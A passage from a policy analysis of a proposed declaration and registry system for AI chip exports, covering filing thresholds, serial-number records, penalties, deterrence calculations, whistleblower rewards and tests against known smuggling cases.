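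The draft's reporting threshold of more than 100 servers in any three months would not stop a seller from splitting its orders. It could still transfer 100 servers each quarter, or $100 million worth a year, without filing a report. The draft also doesn't specify whose transfers to add together. If each company counted only its own, ten shell companies could move $1 billion worth of servers a year unreported. BIS could require companies with the same owner to count their transfers together, but it would need to know who owned them.

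Exempting small orders would spare universities and small firms some paperwork and let analysts concentrate on the largest buyers. In early 2026 Washington considered a licensing rule for foreign purchases of AI chips, with scrutiny that would have varied by order size, according to Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal*. The proposal was withdrawn before BIS formally issued it, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

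Officials can sensibly use order size to decide how closely to check a shipment, but small orders should still be reported. Otherwise, officials can't notice when 30 of them go to one address. The shipments that C4ADS traced averaged about one server each, so a reporting threshold of a single server would fit the known cases much better than 100.

### Who should file?

The manufacturer or first exporter has the serial numbers and usually a reputation to protect. However, CNAS thinks most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips. The draft makes the previous owner responsible for the report, but a previous owner who sells to a smuggler is one of the people with most to hide. The paper's main text instead makes whoever initiates the transaction responsible, and that could be the buyer.

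An importer's report creates a second record under a different government's law, although an importer who is part of a diversion scheme will confirm whatever the seller declared. A freight forwarder knows the actual route and may have no stake in who gets the chips, but its client may not tell it what the goods are, as in Operation Gatekeeper.

The data centre is the only party that can read serial numbers from running machines, and it already has to answer questions from its suppliers. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customer checks, according to Holland & Knight. The supplier could also be required to obtain an installation report.

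Requiring a declaration from only one party would keep costs down, but officials would have no second declaration to compare it with. The best two filers are probably the seller, before shipment, and the data centre, after installation, because the seller has the serial numbers and the data centre has the machines. Customs can confirm the chips' journey between them.

### Which numbers, and for how long?

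Product totals are easier to file than serial numbers and reveal less about a business. They are enough to measure how much computing power a country has imported, but an inspector can't use them to detect that an operator has sold its servers and substituted borrowed ones.

Under the draft regulation, a declaration would include the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can find on the device. This matters because labels are easy to replace, and workers in the Gatekeeper warehouse allegedly replaced them. A declaration should also list the chips inside each server. If it listed only the number on the case, an operator could remove the board with the eight chips and leave the case in its rack.

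Once the register lists individual chips, it needs an entry whenever one is repaired or scrapped. Otherwise an honest data centre that had replaced a faulty board would fail its next inspection. Scrapping is easier to abuse than repair, because an operator could claim to have destroyed chips that it had sold. Officials could ask for the scrapped boards, or at least for a certificate from the recycler. If similar data centres scrapped 2 per cent of their chips each year (an invented rate), a data centre with 8,000 chips would be expected to scrap about 160, and it would have to explain a report of 2,000.

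CNAS suggests that a lack of maintenance requests to the supplier might also expose a fake cloud company, because the company would no longer have chips that need repair.

Requiring declarations only for the first sale would keep the number of filers small, but it would miss transactions like the 41 resales in the Singapore case. The difficulty with covering resales is informing later owners that they must declare them. Under the November 2026 rule, sellers must warn recipients of covered chips that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission, according to National Law Review. Sellers could use a similar notice to tell each buyer to declare any resale.

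### If the importing government doesn't answer

An advance notice to Malaysia is of little use if nobody there reads it. Suppose Malaysia left 15 per cent of chip notices unopened, the same share as for drug precursor notices in PEN Online. If shipments could proceed without a reply, 15 of every 100 sales to front companies would go ahead without a Malaysian check. Requiring a reply would instead delay 15 of every 100 legitimate sales until someone opened the notice.

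For drug precursors, the EU takes the first approach and China takes the second for some exports. For chips, the choice could depend on the buyer. A first-time buyer would need a positive reply, while an established data centre whose earlier installation reports had passed inspection could receive its next order if no reply came within 15 days.

Replica servers can fool inspectors, so a clean record shouldn't permanently exempt a buyer from having to reply. A much larger order than usual could restore the requirement. Officials should accept replies only through the government's own system, to avoid a repeat of the Libyan case.

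### A sale of 1,000 servers

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 1,000 eight-chip servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor. They are worth about $250 million and fly directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. BIS has licensed the sale. The four main records might look like this:

| Record | Who files it | Date in 2027 | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
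| Export notice | Manufacturer | 1 March, with serial numbers added on 16 March | 1,000 servers and their 8,000 chips; the distributor; the data centre, its parent and its address; the licence number; the flight |
| Import acknowledgement | Malaysian customs | 19 March | 1,000 servers arrived for the named data centre |
| Installation report | Data centre | 30 April | 980 servers running, 15 in storage and 5 away for repair, each with its serial number |
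| Resale declaration | Data centre, with the buyer's confirmation | 1 September | 200 serial numbers, the new owner and its parent, the new address |

The distributor also declares its own sale to the data centre. Both sales involve the same serial numbers, so the database counts 1,000 servers instead of 2,000. By September the five repaired machines are back, and the register lists 800 servers at the first data centre and 200 at the second.

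Each gap or contradiction leads to a different question:

| What officials notice | Possible innocent reason | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia can't find the data centre before the flight | It trades under another name | Who ordered the servers? |
| The distributor names a different buyer from the manufacturer | The order changed | Who is the buyer now, and does the licence cover it? |
| No import acknowledgement by 31 March | The flight was late | Where did the forwarder send the cargo? |
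| Customs acknowledges only 800 servers | The cargo was split between two flights | Where are the other 200? |
| No installation report | The building has no power yet | Can an officer or a location check find the servers? |
| The installation report has 50 serial numbers that the manufacturer doesn't recognise | Typing errors | Are those machines substitutes or fakes? |
| The buyer of the 200 servers doesn't confirm the sale | The sale fell through | Who has the servers? |
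| A server arrives for repair from Hong Kong with no declared sale | It was stolen | Who held it last, and are the others still there? |

The first two discrepancies appear while the servers are still in Taiwan, so officials can hold the shipment. The rest appear after it has left. Under the November 2026 rule alone, BIS would have a licence application for the original sale and, if the seller is honest, another for the resale. The rule's published terms do not require an import acknowledgement or an installation report.

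The records would not expose every diversion. If the data centre secretly sold 200 servers and reported nothing, the register would still have all 1,000 in Johor, with no contradiction for anyone to notice. A yearly stocktake would force the operator to admit the loss or lie about particular serial numbers. If it lied, an officer who checked 20 serial numbers at random would come across at least one missing server with a probability of about

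1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

or 99 per cent. The officer would still have to make sure that the machines were real.

### Who would hold the database?

CNAS would give the job to BIS, and companies would email their spreadsheets to a dedicated address. An online form would be better because it could reject a row with a missing digit or a serial number that another company had already declared. It could also create an alert when an installation report was overdue, which BIS's present system for end-use checks does not do.

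CNAS argues that BIS could run its notification scheme without a larger budget. Convergence Analysis considers the bureau badly underfunded and doubts it could enforce a registry without more money. Both may be right, since BIS could collect spreadsheets cheaply but would need much more money to investigate them. In mid-2025 BIS's annual budget was $191 million, including about $55 million for export enforcement. CNAS supported a White House request to raise the total to $313 million and cited an earlier recommendation of $25 million for better data, software and analysts.

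The number of false alarms would largely determine how many staff BIS needed. Suppose companies filed 100,000 declarations a year and an official needed four hours to resolve each discrepancy. If 5 per cent of the declarations had a discrepancy, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. If 70 per cent did, as with the larger chemical totals declared to OPCW, it would take about 156 staff. The volumes are invented, but the comparison shows why it would be worth agreeing on units, dates and product codes before the first filing.

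BIS has an advantage over other possible hosts because it can refuse a licence or open an investigation. A separate organisation like the one *OHGOOD* describes might be easier for foreign governments to trust, but it would have to ask someone else to act. Alternatively, each government could keep its own register and exchange notices, as governments do through PEN Online. Malaysia could then require filings under its own law, and its minister would not have to ask for a list of importers.

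### Confidentiality and sovereignty

A database of chip purchases would reveal which companies were expanding, how fast and where. CNAS's draft also asks for purchase orders, which normally include prices. Competitors would value this information, and so would foreign intelligence services, because it would show where large AI data centres are. The simplest protection is to collect less. Officials need the parties, places and serial numbers to trace a server, but usually not the price.

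US law exempts export filings from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. A new declaration to BIS would need a similar guarantee, along with rules on what BIS could share with other governments. Malaysia, for example, needs to see shipments to Malaysia but not shipments to Japan.

Two governments could also match records without exchanging them in full. Each would use a one-way function to turn its serial numbers into codes that are hard to reverse, and they would then compare the codes. Because serial numbers follow predictable patterns, an outsider who knew the function could try every likely number until a code matched. A secret key shared by the two governments would prevent that, but either government could still guess the other's numbers in the same way, so they would need some trust or a more elaborate protocol.

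Sharing a notice carries its own risk, because a corrupt official could warn the buyer that investigators are interested. The importing government needs to know that a shipment is coming, but not always why BIS has questions about it.

If Washington makes foreign companies report to it on sales abroad, Convergence Analysis expects American allies to object to this as an overreach of US power and surveillance. Supporters can reply that the chips are already subject to US law and that a declaration forbids nothing, but this answers the legal objection better than the political one. A Malaysian company may accept that it needs a licence to buy the chips and still resent telling a foreign government each time it moves them to another building. If the company reported to its own government instead, and that government told Washington only about cross-border shipments and unexplained gaps, Washington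 would know less but might get more cooperation.

### What would it cost, and what does industry say?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates in a notice that an electronic export filing takes three minutes. Its estimates for another set of reporting requirements range from five seconds to four hours per response, according to PRIA's summary in *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026). The estimated total for that set is 97,456 hours for 2,224,151 respondents, or about 2.6 minutes each.

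Checking a company takes much longer than filling in a form. According to PRIA's *More Time for Techies*, when BIS extended a deadline for chip designers in 2026, it expected 20 more approved designers to add 385 hours of paperwork. That is about 19 hours each. A chip declaration could therefore take minutes if the seller only had to copy its own records, but days if the seller also had to investigate the buyer's owners.

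At three minutes each, 100,000 declarations would take 5,000 hours a year. This excludes the initial cost of changing company software, which could be large for a distributor that doesn't track serial numbers. CNAS expects the burden to be minor because large sellers already have most of the data and small ones make few enough sales to report by hand, but it doesn't publish a cost estimate. Holland & Knight says the November 2026 rule creates "a significant new compliance burden", but that includes licences and customer checks as well as monthly reports.

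The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes the Chip Security Act. Its president objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). This objection doesn't apply to declarations, which require no change to the chip. Trade associations also want proof that location checks work on a global scale before they become law, a demand that doesn't apply to declarations either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that nobody can produce such proof while the industry opposes deployment. BIS could test declarations more gradually, for instance by adding serial numbers to its monthly reports for a year and counting the errors.

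The worry about losing customers does apply to declarations too. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that foreign governments might distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although it notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale. A written record is less intrusive than software that reports from inside a data centre, but a buyer that doesn't want Washington to know how many chips it has would object to both. It is unknown how many buyers feel that strongly, but sales covered by the new monthly reports may provide the first evidence.

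## What penalties would make a false or missing declaration costly?

Penalties for a false declaration have to outweigh what a smuggler gains by filing one. BIS could impose them without a new law by adding a chip declaration to its export regulations, as it did with the monthly reports of November 2026. A false or missing declaration would then violate those regulations and carry the same maximum fine as an unlicensed export.

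### The current maximums

The civil maximum for most export violations is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, as Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress. The government normally raises such amounts each year for inflation. It kept the 2025 levels for 2026 because a shutdown had stopped officials from publishing the price index it needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. The civil amounts in eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* therefore still apply. The table adds the criminal maximums from the statutes.

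| Offence | Civil maximum | Criminal maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | $374,474 or twice the transaction value | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Filing an export declaration late | $1,740 a day, up to $17,412 | None for lateness alone |
| Filing a false export declaration, or none | $17,412 | $10,000 and five years in prison |

The $17,412 fine for a bad export filing is only about 7 per cent of the price of one AI server. But a false filing also violates BIS's regulations, so BIS can seek the much larger penalty in the first row.

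BIS has sanctions besides fines. A denial order bars a company from exporting US-controlled goods and forbids others to supply it with them. Officials can also seize the goods, or put a foreign company on the Entity List without a conviction. In the fiscal year to September 2025, BIS issued 29 denial orders, made 232 seizures and added 142 parties to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. A denial order could ruin a server maker that depends on Nvidia chips, but a front company can reopen under another name.

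Malaysia caps its fines at fixed amounts. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, an individual who knowingly breaches the 30-day notice duty faces a fine of up to RM10 million (roughly $2.5 million), ten years in prison or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. A separate scale applies to unknowing breaches. A fixed maximum matters less as shipments grow, because RM20 million is about the value of a $5 million shipment but only 2 per cent of a $250 million one.

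In October 2026, exporting AI chips to China was not yet a crime in itself in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reported in *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* that the government was planning controls that would carry up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. The fine is little more than a third of the price of one server, so a large smuggler would worry only about the prison term.

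### What the government has to prove

Civil export penalties carry strict liability, which means the government doesn't have to prove what the offender knew. A US appeals court confirmed this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). To penalize a missing declaration, BIS would need to show only that a company sold the servers, that the sale required a declaration and that the company didn't file one.

A crime is harder to prove because exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Roughly, prosecutors must show that the exporter knew its conduct was unlawful. BIS is also reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge, so strict liability may matter less in practice.

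A declaration makes it easier to prove what a seller knew, because it puts a name, a date and a stated buyer on file before anyone becomes suspicious. If a distributor declares on 1 March that 200 servers are going to Johor, but its staff discussed delivery to Shenzhen in February emails, prosecutors can show that it lied and charge it with making a false statement, even if they never find the servers.

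The indictment of Greg Lui, the Californian computer dealer, relies partly on a comparison of this kind. It cites a packing list showing that 27 H100 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon after, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

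An honest seller commits no crime by repeating a buyer's lie, so the buyer should sign its own statement about where the servers will be and who will use them. Otherwise each party can claim that it relied on the other.

### How likely must detection be?

The simplest model of deterrence assumes a risk-neutral trader, one who cares only about average profit. An illegal shipment brings a gain G if nobody detects it. If officials detect it, which happens with probability p, the trader loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The expected profit is

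(1 − p) × G − p × F

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G ÷ (G + F)

Take a $5 million shipment that would bring a gain of $1 million. A fine of twice the value is $10 million, so the probability of detection must be at least

1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Other penalties for the same shipment give very different results:

| What the trader loses | F | Detection needed |
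|---|---|---|
| Four times the value, as a bill in Congress proposes | $20 million | 5% |
| Twice the value, plus the servers | $15 million | 6% |
| Twice the value | $10 million | 9% |
| Malaysia's maximum for a company | About $5 million | 17% |
| Everything a shell company owns | $50,000 | 95% |
| The maximum for a late US export filing | $17,412 | 98% |

How likely a fine must be to deter the trader also depends on the gain. If the same shipment brought $3 million, the trader would need to face a 23 per cent chance of a $10 million fine (3 ÷ 13).

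Epoch AI's median guess was that 25 per cent of chip smuggling is detected, well above 9 per cent, yet the smuggling continues. One explanation is that many detected schemes never lead to a penalty, and p is the chance of paying the penalty. If investigators detected a quarter of shipments but collected the full fine for only a fifth of those, p would be 5 per cent. Smugglers may also earn more than the example assumes, or underestimate the risk.

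Declarations could increase the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Each false declaration is a separate violation, so a trader caught on the tenth false declaration could also be fined for the first nine. The government has five years to bring such cases. A bill introduced in April 2026 would extend this to ten years, according to Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The extra time would help investigators pursue schemes they discover years later, if companies had kept the serial numbers.

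### What offenders have paid

BIS sometimes imposes the maximum penalty. In February 2026 it settled with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, for about $252.5 million over shipments through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. That was twice the value of the transactions, and Mondaq's *Export enforcement update huge penalty imposed for semiconductor re-exports to China* calls such a penalty uncommon. The company also agreed to two annual audits and faces a suspended denial order.

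In a much smaller case, a Californian manufacturer committed 18 violations by selling about $400,000 worth of industrial brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million in April 2026 but suspended it, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The penalty could exceed four times the value of the sales because the $374,474 maximum applies to each violation.

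Exyte Management paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List. The case resembles an undeclared resale of AI servers because the violation took place after delivery.

BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, through 53 administrative actions. But $95 million came from one company, the chip-design software maker Cadence. The other 52 actions averaged about $250,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Many of them probably involved small transactions, so the average doesn't show how BIS would treat a large chip smuggler.

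Peters argued that the maximums are too low to deter offenders, comparing them with US arms-export law, which allows about $1.2 million for each unlawful transaction. The comparison is weak for AI chips, because a penalty of twice the shipment's value exceeds $1.2 million for any shipment worth more than $600,000 (three servers).

U.S. Congress' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025). A similar Senate bill was in committee in August.

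### When the offender can't pay

Higher fines do nothing to deter a shell company with $50,000 in the bank, because it can't lose more than it has. The probability of detection needed to deter it stays at 95 per cent (1 ÷ 1.05) whether the fine is $10 million or $20 million. Seizing the servers may not cost the shell anything either, if its customer in China paid for them.

Prison can deter the people behind the company if they are in a country that will arrest or extradite them. If an owner would give up $2 million to avoid the likely sentence, the probability of detection needed to deter them falls to about 33 per cent. But sentences can be short. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

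Officials could also require new buyers to provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer, much as US customs requires bonds from importers. With a $5 million guarantee, a 17 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter the same shell company. The insurer would also have a reason to find out whether the buyer had a data centre. Honest start-ups would have to pay for the guarantee too, but officials could limit the cost by releasing it once an inspection confirms that the servers are in place.

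### Sellers that ignore warning signs

A large server maker can pay a fine that its customer can't. BIS counts awareness of a high probability of a violation as knowledge, so a seller can be liable for ignoring obvious signs of diversion. But a Senate report found that BIS had never brought a case against a company on that basis, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade compliance flash senate committee releases report assessing commerce's enforcement*. The law firm notes that the US government has won major penalties under similar wording in its law against foreign bribery.

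Declarations would provide better evidence for these cases. If Malaysia responded to an export notice by saying it couldn't find the data centre, and the seller shipped the servers anyway, BIS would have a dated record of the warning. Without some liability for ignoring such warning signs, a seller would be safer not questioning its customers.

If the liability were too broad, sellers might refuse every unfamiliar customer, including honest ones. BIS could reduce this risk by specifying the checks it expects and protecting sellers that carry them out and report their doubts before shipment.

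### Mistakes and voluntary disclosure

Most discrepancies in a declaration system would probably be mistakes, as they appear to be in chemical trade. Companies that risked a huge fine for a mistyped serial number might hide their errors instead of correcting them. BIS already penalizes only a minority of cases. In fiscal year 2025, it sent 455 warning letters, more than eight for every administrative action it completed.

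The fine for late export filings is another useful model, because it grows by the day and reaches its maximum after ten days. For chips, BIS could let companies correct typing errors without a penalty and fine them by the day for late reports. Only companies that lied or couldn't account for their servers would face fines based on the value of the goods.

Under guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, companies that report their own violations already generally have the starting point for a fine halved. For an egregious violation involving a $5 million shipment, the starting point is up to $10 million without disclosure and up to $5 million with it.

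A 50 per cent discount may not be enough to make companies confess. A company that confesses pays $5 million for certain, while one that stays silent pays $10 million only if it is caught. On these numbers alone, confessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. With a 90 per cent discount, it would be cheaper at any chance above 10 per cent. Companies also have other reasons to come forward, such as the hope of avoiding criminal charges. The discount could be largest for those that report missing servers within days, while investigators might still find them.

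### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees may know that servers have left a building long before a declaration is due. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the Commerce Department pay people whose information leads to a fine 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Foreigners could claim rewards too. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for their job back and double the lost pay.

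The Senate passed the whistleblower bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), but no House vote had been reported by early December. The Senate included three other chip bills in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of them was the Chip Security Act, which includes a duty to report diversion. The final text of the defence bill was still under negotiation in November.

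Supporters point to a similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. But many of the commission's targets are large companies that can pay. If BIS fined a shell company $10 million but collected only $50,000, the informant would get at most $15,000. A tip about a solvent server maker that paid the same fine in full would earn the informant $1 million to $3 million.

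Compliance and internal audit staff may be the first to notice a false buyer, but an extra rule would generally bar them from claiming a reward until 120 days after they reported the problem internally. They could claim sooner if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that disclosure was necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

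## Do declarations detect diversion that other controls miss?

Declarations use up honest companies' time and money, so they are worth having only if they expose diversion that other controls miss. Those controls are licences, sellers' checks on their customers, end-use checks and location checks. Each relies on different evidence, so one may catch a diversion that another misses. A whistleblower can also expose a diversion that appears in no government file.

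The table compares them on the five routes of diversion. It assumes the same declarations as in the sale of 1,000 servers: a notice before shipment, an import acknowledgement, an installation report and a declaration of each resale, linked by serial number.

| | Licence | Seller's checks | End-use check | Location check | Declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The planned sale | The buyer's papers and premises | The machines at one site | A chip's rough position | Reported sales, arrivals and installations |
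| When | Before shipment | Mostly before the sale | The day of the visit | Whenever the chip replies | Before shipment, on arrival, after installation, at resale |
| 1. False buyer | Can expose a sham; good forgeries defeat it | Can expose a sham; corrupt staff defeat them | Can expose a sham; borrowed premises defeat it | Works only after the chip has left; silence defeats it | Can expose a sham before shipment; a shared lie defeats them |
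| 2. Resale after delivery | No application to review | Usually end at delivery; replicas can defeat a later audit | Can find machines missing; replicas or an early visit defeat it | Can detect a move abroad; a local sale defeats it | Strongest here; a false stocktake defeats them until someone visits |
| 3. Misdescribed goods | No application to review | Cover only the earlier purchase; a plausible local buyer defeats them | Can find machines missing, if officers know where to go | Can detect the move later; keeping the chip offline defeats it | Can reveal a missing installation; an unreported first sale defeats them |
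| 4. Disguised designer | Covers the named designer; a front company defeats it | The foundry can study the design; a convincing front defeats them | Can expose an empty office; a working design firm defeats it | No use, because the hidden designer controls the chip's software | Give quantities; a shared false name defeats them |
| 5. Remote use | Covers large, known rentals; hidden customers defeat it | Can cover the customer list; shell customers defeat them | Every machine is in place; needs customer records | Every chip is in place | Nothing to report |

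### False buyers and later resales

A front company can use the same forged papers for a licence application and a seller's questionnaire, but a seller that looks beyond the papers may still catch the lie. In October 2023 an American who claimed to represent a Thai company allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified that they weren't going to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Three months later he asked the seller to add two associates to an email about its compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them had a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was included.

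The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't. The sale fell through, although the buyer had paid more than $20 million. A later order for 500 servers through another Thai company also fell through. Nvidia cited the case as proof that its checks work, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. A notice to the Thai government might have led to the same discovery, but it would have added little because the seller never shipped the servers.

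Sellers' checks have failed elsewhere. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason to want the sale, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In Taiwan, company staff had to visit any customer that bought more than eight high-end AI servers, yet an alleged smuggling group obtained 130, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). An advance notice gives the buyer's name to an official who earns nothing from the sale.

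A pre-licence visit does the same, but BIS completed only 54 in fiscal year 2025. A location check can't help until someone switches the chip on, and by then a front company may have sent it to China.

Declarations should add most to other controls when someone resells chips after a genuine delivery. The reseller won't apply for a licence, and inspectors doing an end-use check may come too early or mistake replicas for the real machines. With declarations, the buyer has to keep accounting for the machines whose serial numbers the manufacturer listed, but this works only if the law covers resales and somebody checks the buyer's reports against that list.

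A working location check could expose a move to China sooner than a missing report would. Nvidia has said it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But such a tool can't detect local sales or identify the new owner of a chip that has stopped responding. Declarations can identify that owner and can also cover older chips whose owners never install the software. CNAS suggests combining the two methods, so that BIS could ask a declared owner to verify a chip's location and report the result.

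Nvidia's own records may not be complete enough to replace a government register. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports a company spokesman's claim that Nvidia tracks all transactions in its chips, including second-hand sales of older models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Megaspeed case, in which Nvidia reportedly catalogued about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported.

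### Hidden goods, hidden designers and rented chips

A smuggler who hides servers under a false description won't apply for a licence or notify anyone of the export. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. Only a record made before the export can help officials detect these shipments. If the manufacturer has reported a machine and nobody reports installing it, officials have a reason to ask where it is.

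That earlier record must include domestic sales. In Operation Gatekeeper, buyers told some suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States, so a duty to declare only exports would not have covered those purchases. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to identify the end user even when the buyer is American. An officer who visited the supposed customer would find no servers, but would first need a reason to go. A location check would help only if the chip later connected to the internet from China.

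When a restricted company hides that it is a chip's designer, the declarations all contain the same false name, although the quantities might look implausible. A location check is useless in this case because the restricted company designs the chip and writes its software. The best evidence is in the design, which the foundry can study before it makes any chips.

Declarations do not help detect remote use, because chips can be exactly where their owner declared them while a company in another country uses them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times, though that figure includes more than AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, according to a senator's letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed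 Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The November 2026 licence requirement for large rentals does more to address this route than any record of shipments could. An inspector can also help, but only if they read the data centre's contracts and customer files as well as count its machines.

### How often would a flag be right?

CNAS argues that notifications would make diversion easier to detect, but doesn't estimate by how much. It also says that BIS and the chip companies know too little about smuggling to evaluate current enforcement properly. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages and identifies 11 possible tactics. This is useful for planning controls, but the paper doesn't give a detection rate. None of the research described above on precursors, scheduled chemicals or trade with Russia measures how much additional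 diversion declarations detect, either.

The following calculation is therefore only an illustration, with invented rates. Suppose that companies file 10,000 declarations a year and that 2 per cent of them, or 200, involve diversion. A computer compares each declaration with the other records and flags those that don't match. It flags 60 per cent of the diversions and 5 per cent of the honest declarations:

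true flags = 200 × 0.60 = 120

false flags = 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Of the 610 flags, 120 (about one in five) are correct. In 100 error-free inspections, officers would find about 2 diversions by choosing declarations at random and about 20 by choosing from the flags.

Smugglers would probably learn which discrepancies attract attention. If they adapted so well that matching flagged only 20 per cent of diversions, the results would be much worse:

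| | 60% of diversions flagged | 20% of diversions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 120 | 40 |
| False flags | 490 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 8% |
| Diversions with no flag | 80 | 160 |
| Found in 100 inspections chosen from flags | About 20 | About 8 |
| Found in 100 random inspections | About 2 | About 2 |

Inspectors would still find almost four times as much diversion by following the flags as by choosing at random. But the absence of a flag would offer little reassurance, because 160 of the 9,470 unflagged declarations (1.7 per cent) would involve diversion, compared with 2 per cent of all declarations. Inspectors should therefore spend some of their visits on unflagged buyers. If they visited 80 flagged sites and 20 chosen at random from the rest, they would find about 6 diversions, instead of about 8 from 100 flagged sites, but they might also learn what matching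 was missing.

The number of false flags matters as much as the number of true ones. If matching flagged 60 per cent of diversions and 70 per cent of honest chip declarations, as high as the mismatch rate for the OPCW's larger chemical totals, then 200 diversions and 9,800 honest declarations would produce 120 true flags and 6,860 false ones. Only 1.7 per cent of the flags would be right, so officers would do slightly better by choosing declarations at random, which would be right 2 per cent of the time.

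Office work can remove many false flags before inspectors travel. At four hours each, the 610 flags in the first example would take 2,440 hours to check, which is work for between one and two full-time staff. If these staff cleared 80 per cent of the honest companies by telephone and from documents, and never cleared a smuggler by mistake, 120 true flags and 98 false ones would remain. 100 inspections would then find about 55 diversions.

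A smuggler with a plausible explanation would get through some of these reviews, so the figure of 55 is optimistic. The staff would also need to read Chinese company records, but BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers of its own in May 2024, according to CNAS.

Two further assumptions favour declarations. The estimate assumes that inspections are perfect, but replicas might fool real officers half the time, which would cut the 20 finds to 10. The 10,000 declarations also exclude sales that nobody reports, which officials can detect only through gaps in someone else's records.

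### Would declarations have exposed the known cases?

The documented cases allow a rougher test. Suppose a full declaration system had been in force throughout, including for domestic sales, with an import acknowledgement due two weeks after shipment and an installation report due six weeks after delivery. The table shows the earliest point at which two records could have conflicted, counting from dates in court documents and press reports. Most of the conduct has been alleged but not proved.

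| Case | Earliest possible mismatch | What could have hidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Mid-December 2024: supposed users report no installation | A false installation report |
| Janford Realtor | Six weeks after its first purchase: no installation | A false installation report |
| Supermicro servers | Before the first large shipment: buyer lacks power or space | False leases, then replicas |
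| Singapore servers | Mid-July 2024: Aperia reports no installation | A false installation report |
| Megaspeed | Six weeks after any delivery it couldn't account for | Nothing to hide if the chips stayed and customers rented them |
| TSMC silicon in Huawei chips | None | The same false name in both records |
| Lui | Six weeks after 27 servers reached Kuala Lumpur: no installation | A false report from an accomplice in Malaysia |
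| Taiwan servers | At the port: machines registered in Taiwan turn up for export | A false description and no check of serial numbers |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | Unknown, because the earlier sales are not public | A first sale outside the system |
| Thai orders | Before shipment, but the seller's checks stopped the sale anyway | A convincing Thai office |

In Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu's exports began in October 2024, so an installation report for the first chips would have been overdue by mid-December, five months before agents visited the warehouse. According to Fox, agents found an invoice in the warehouse for 100 H200s that named an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination. If the supplier had notified the Australian government, officials could have asked the company about its order, and no matching import would have arrived.

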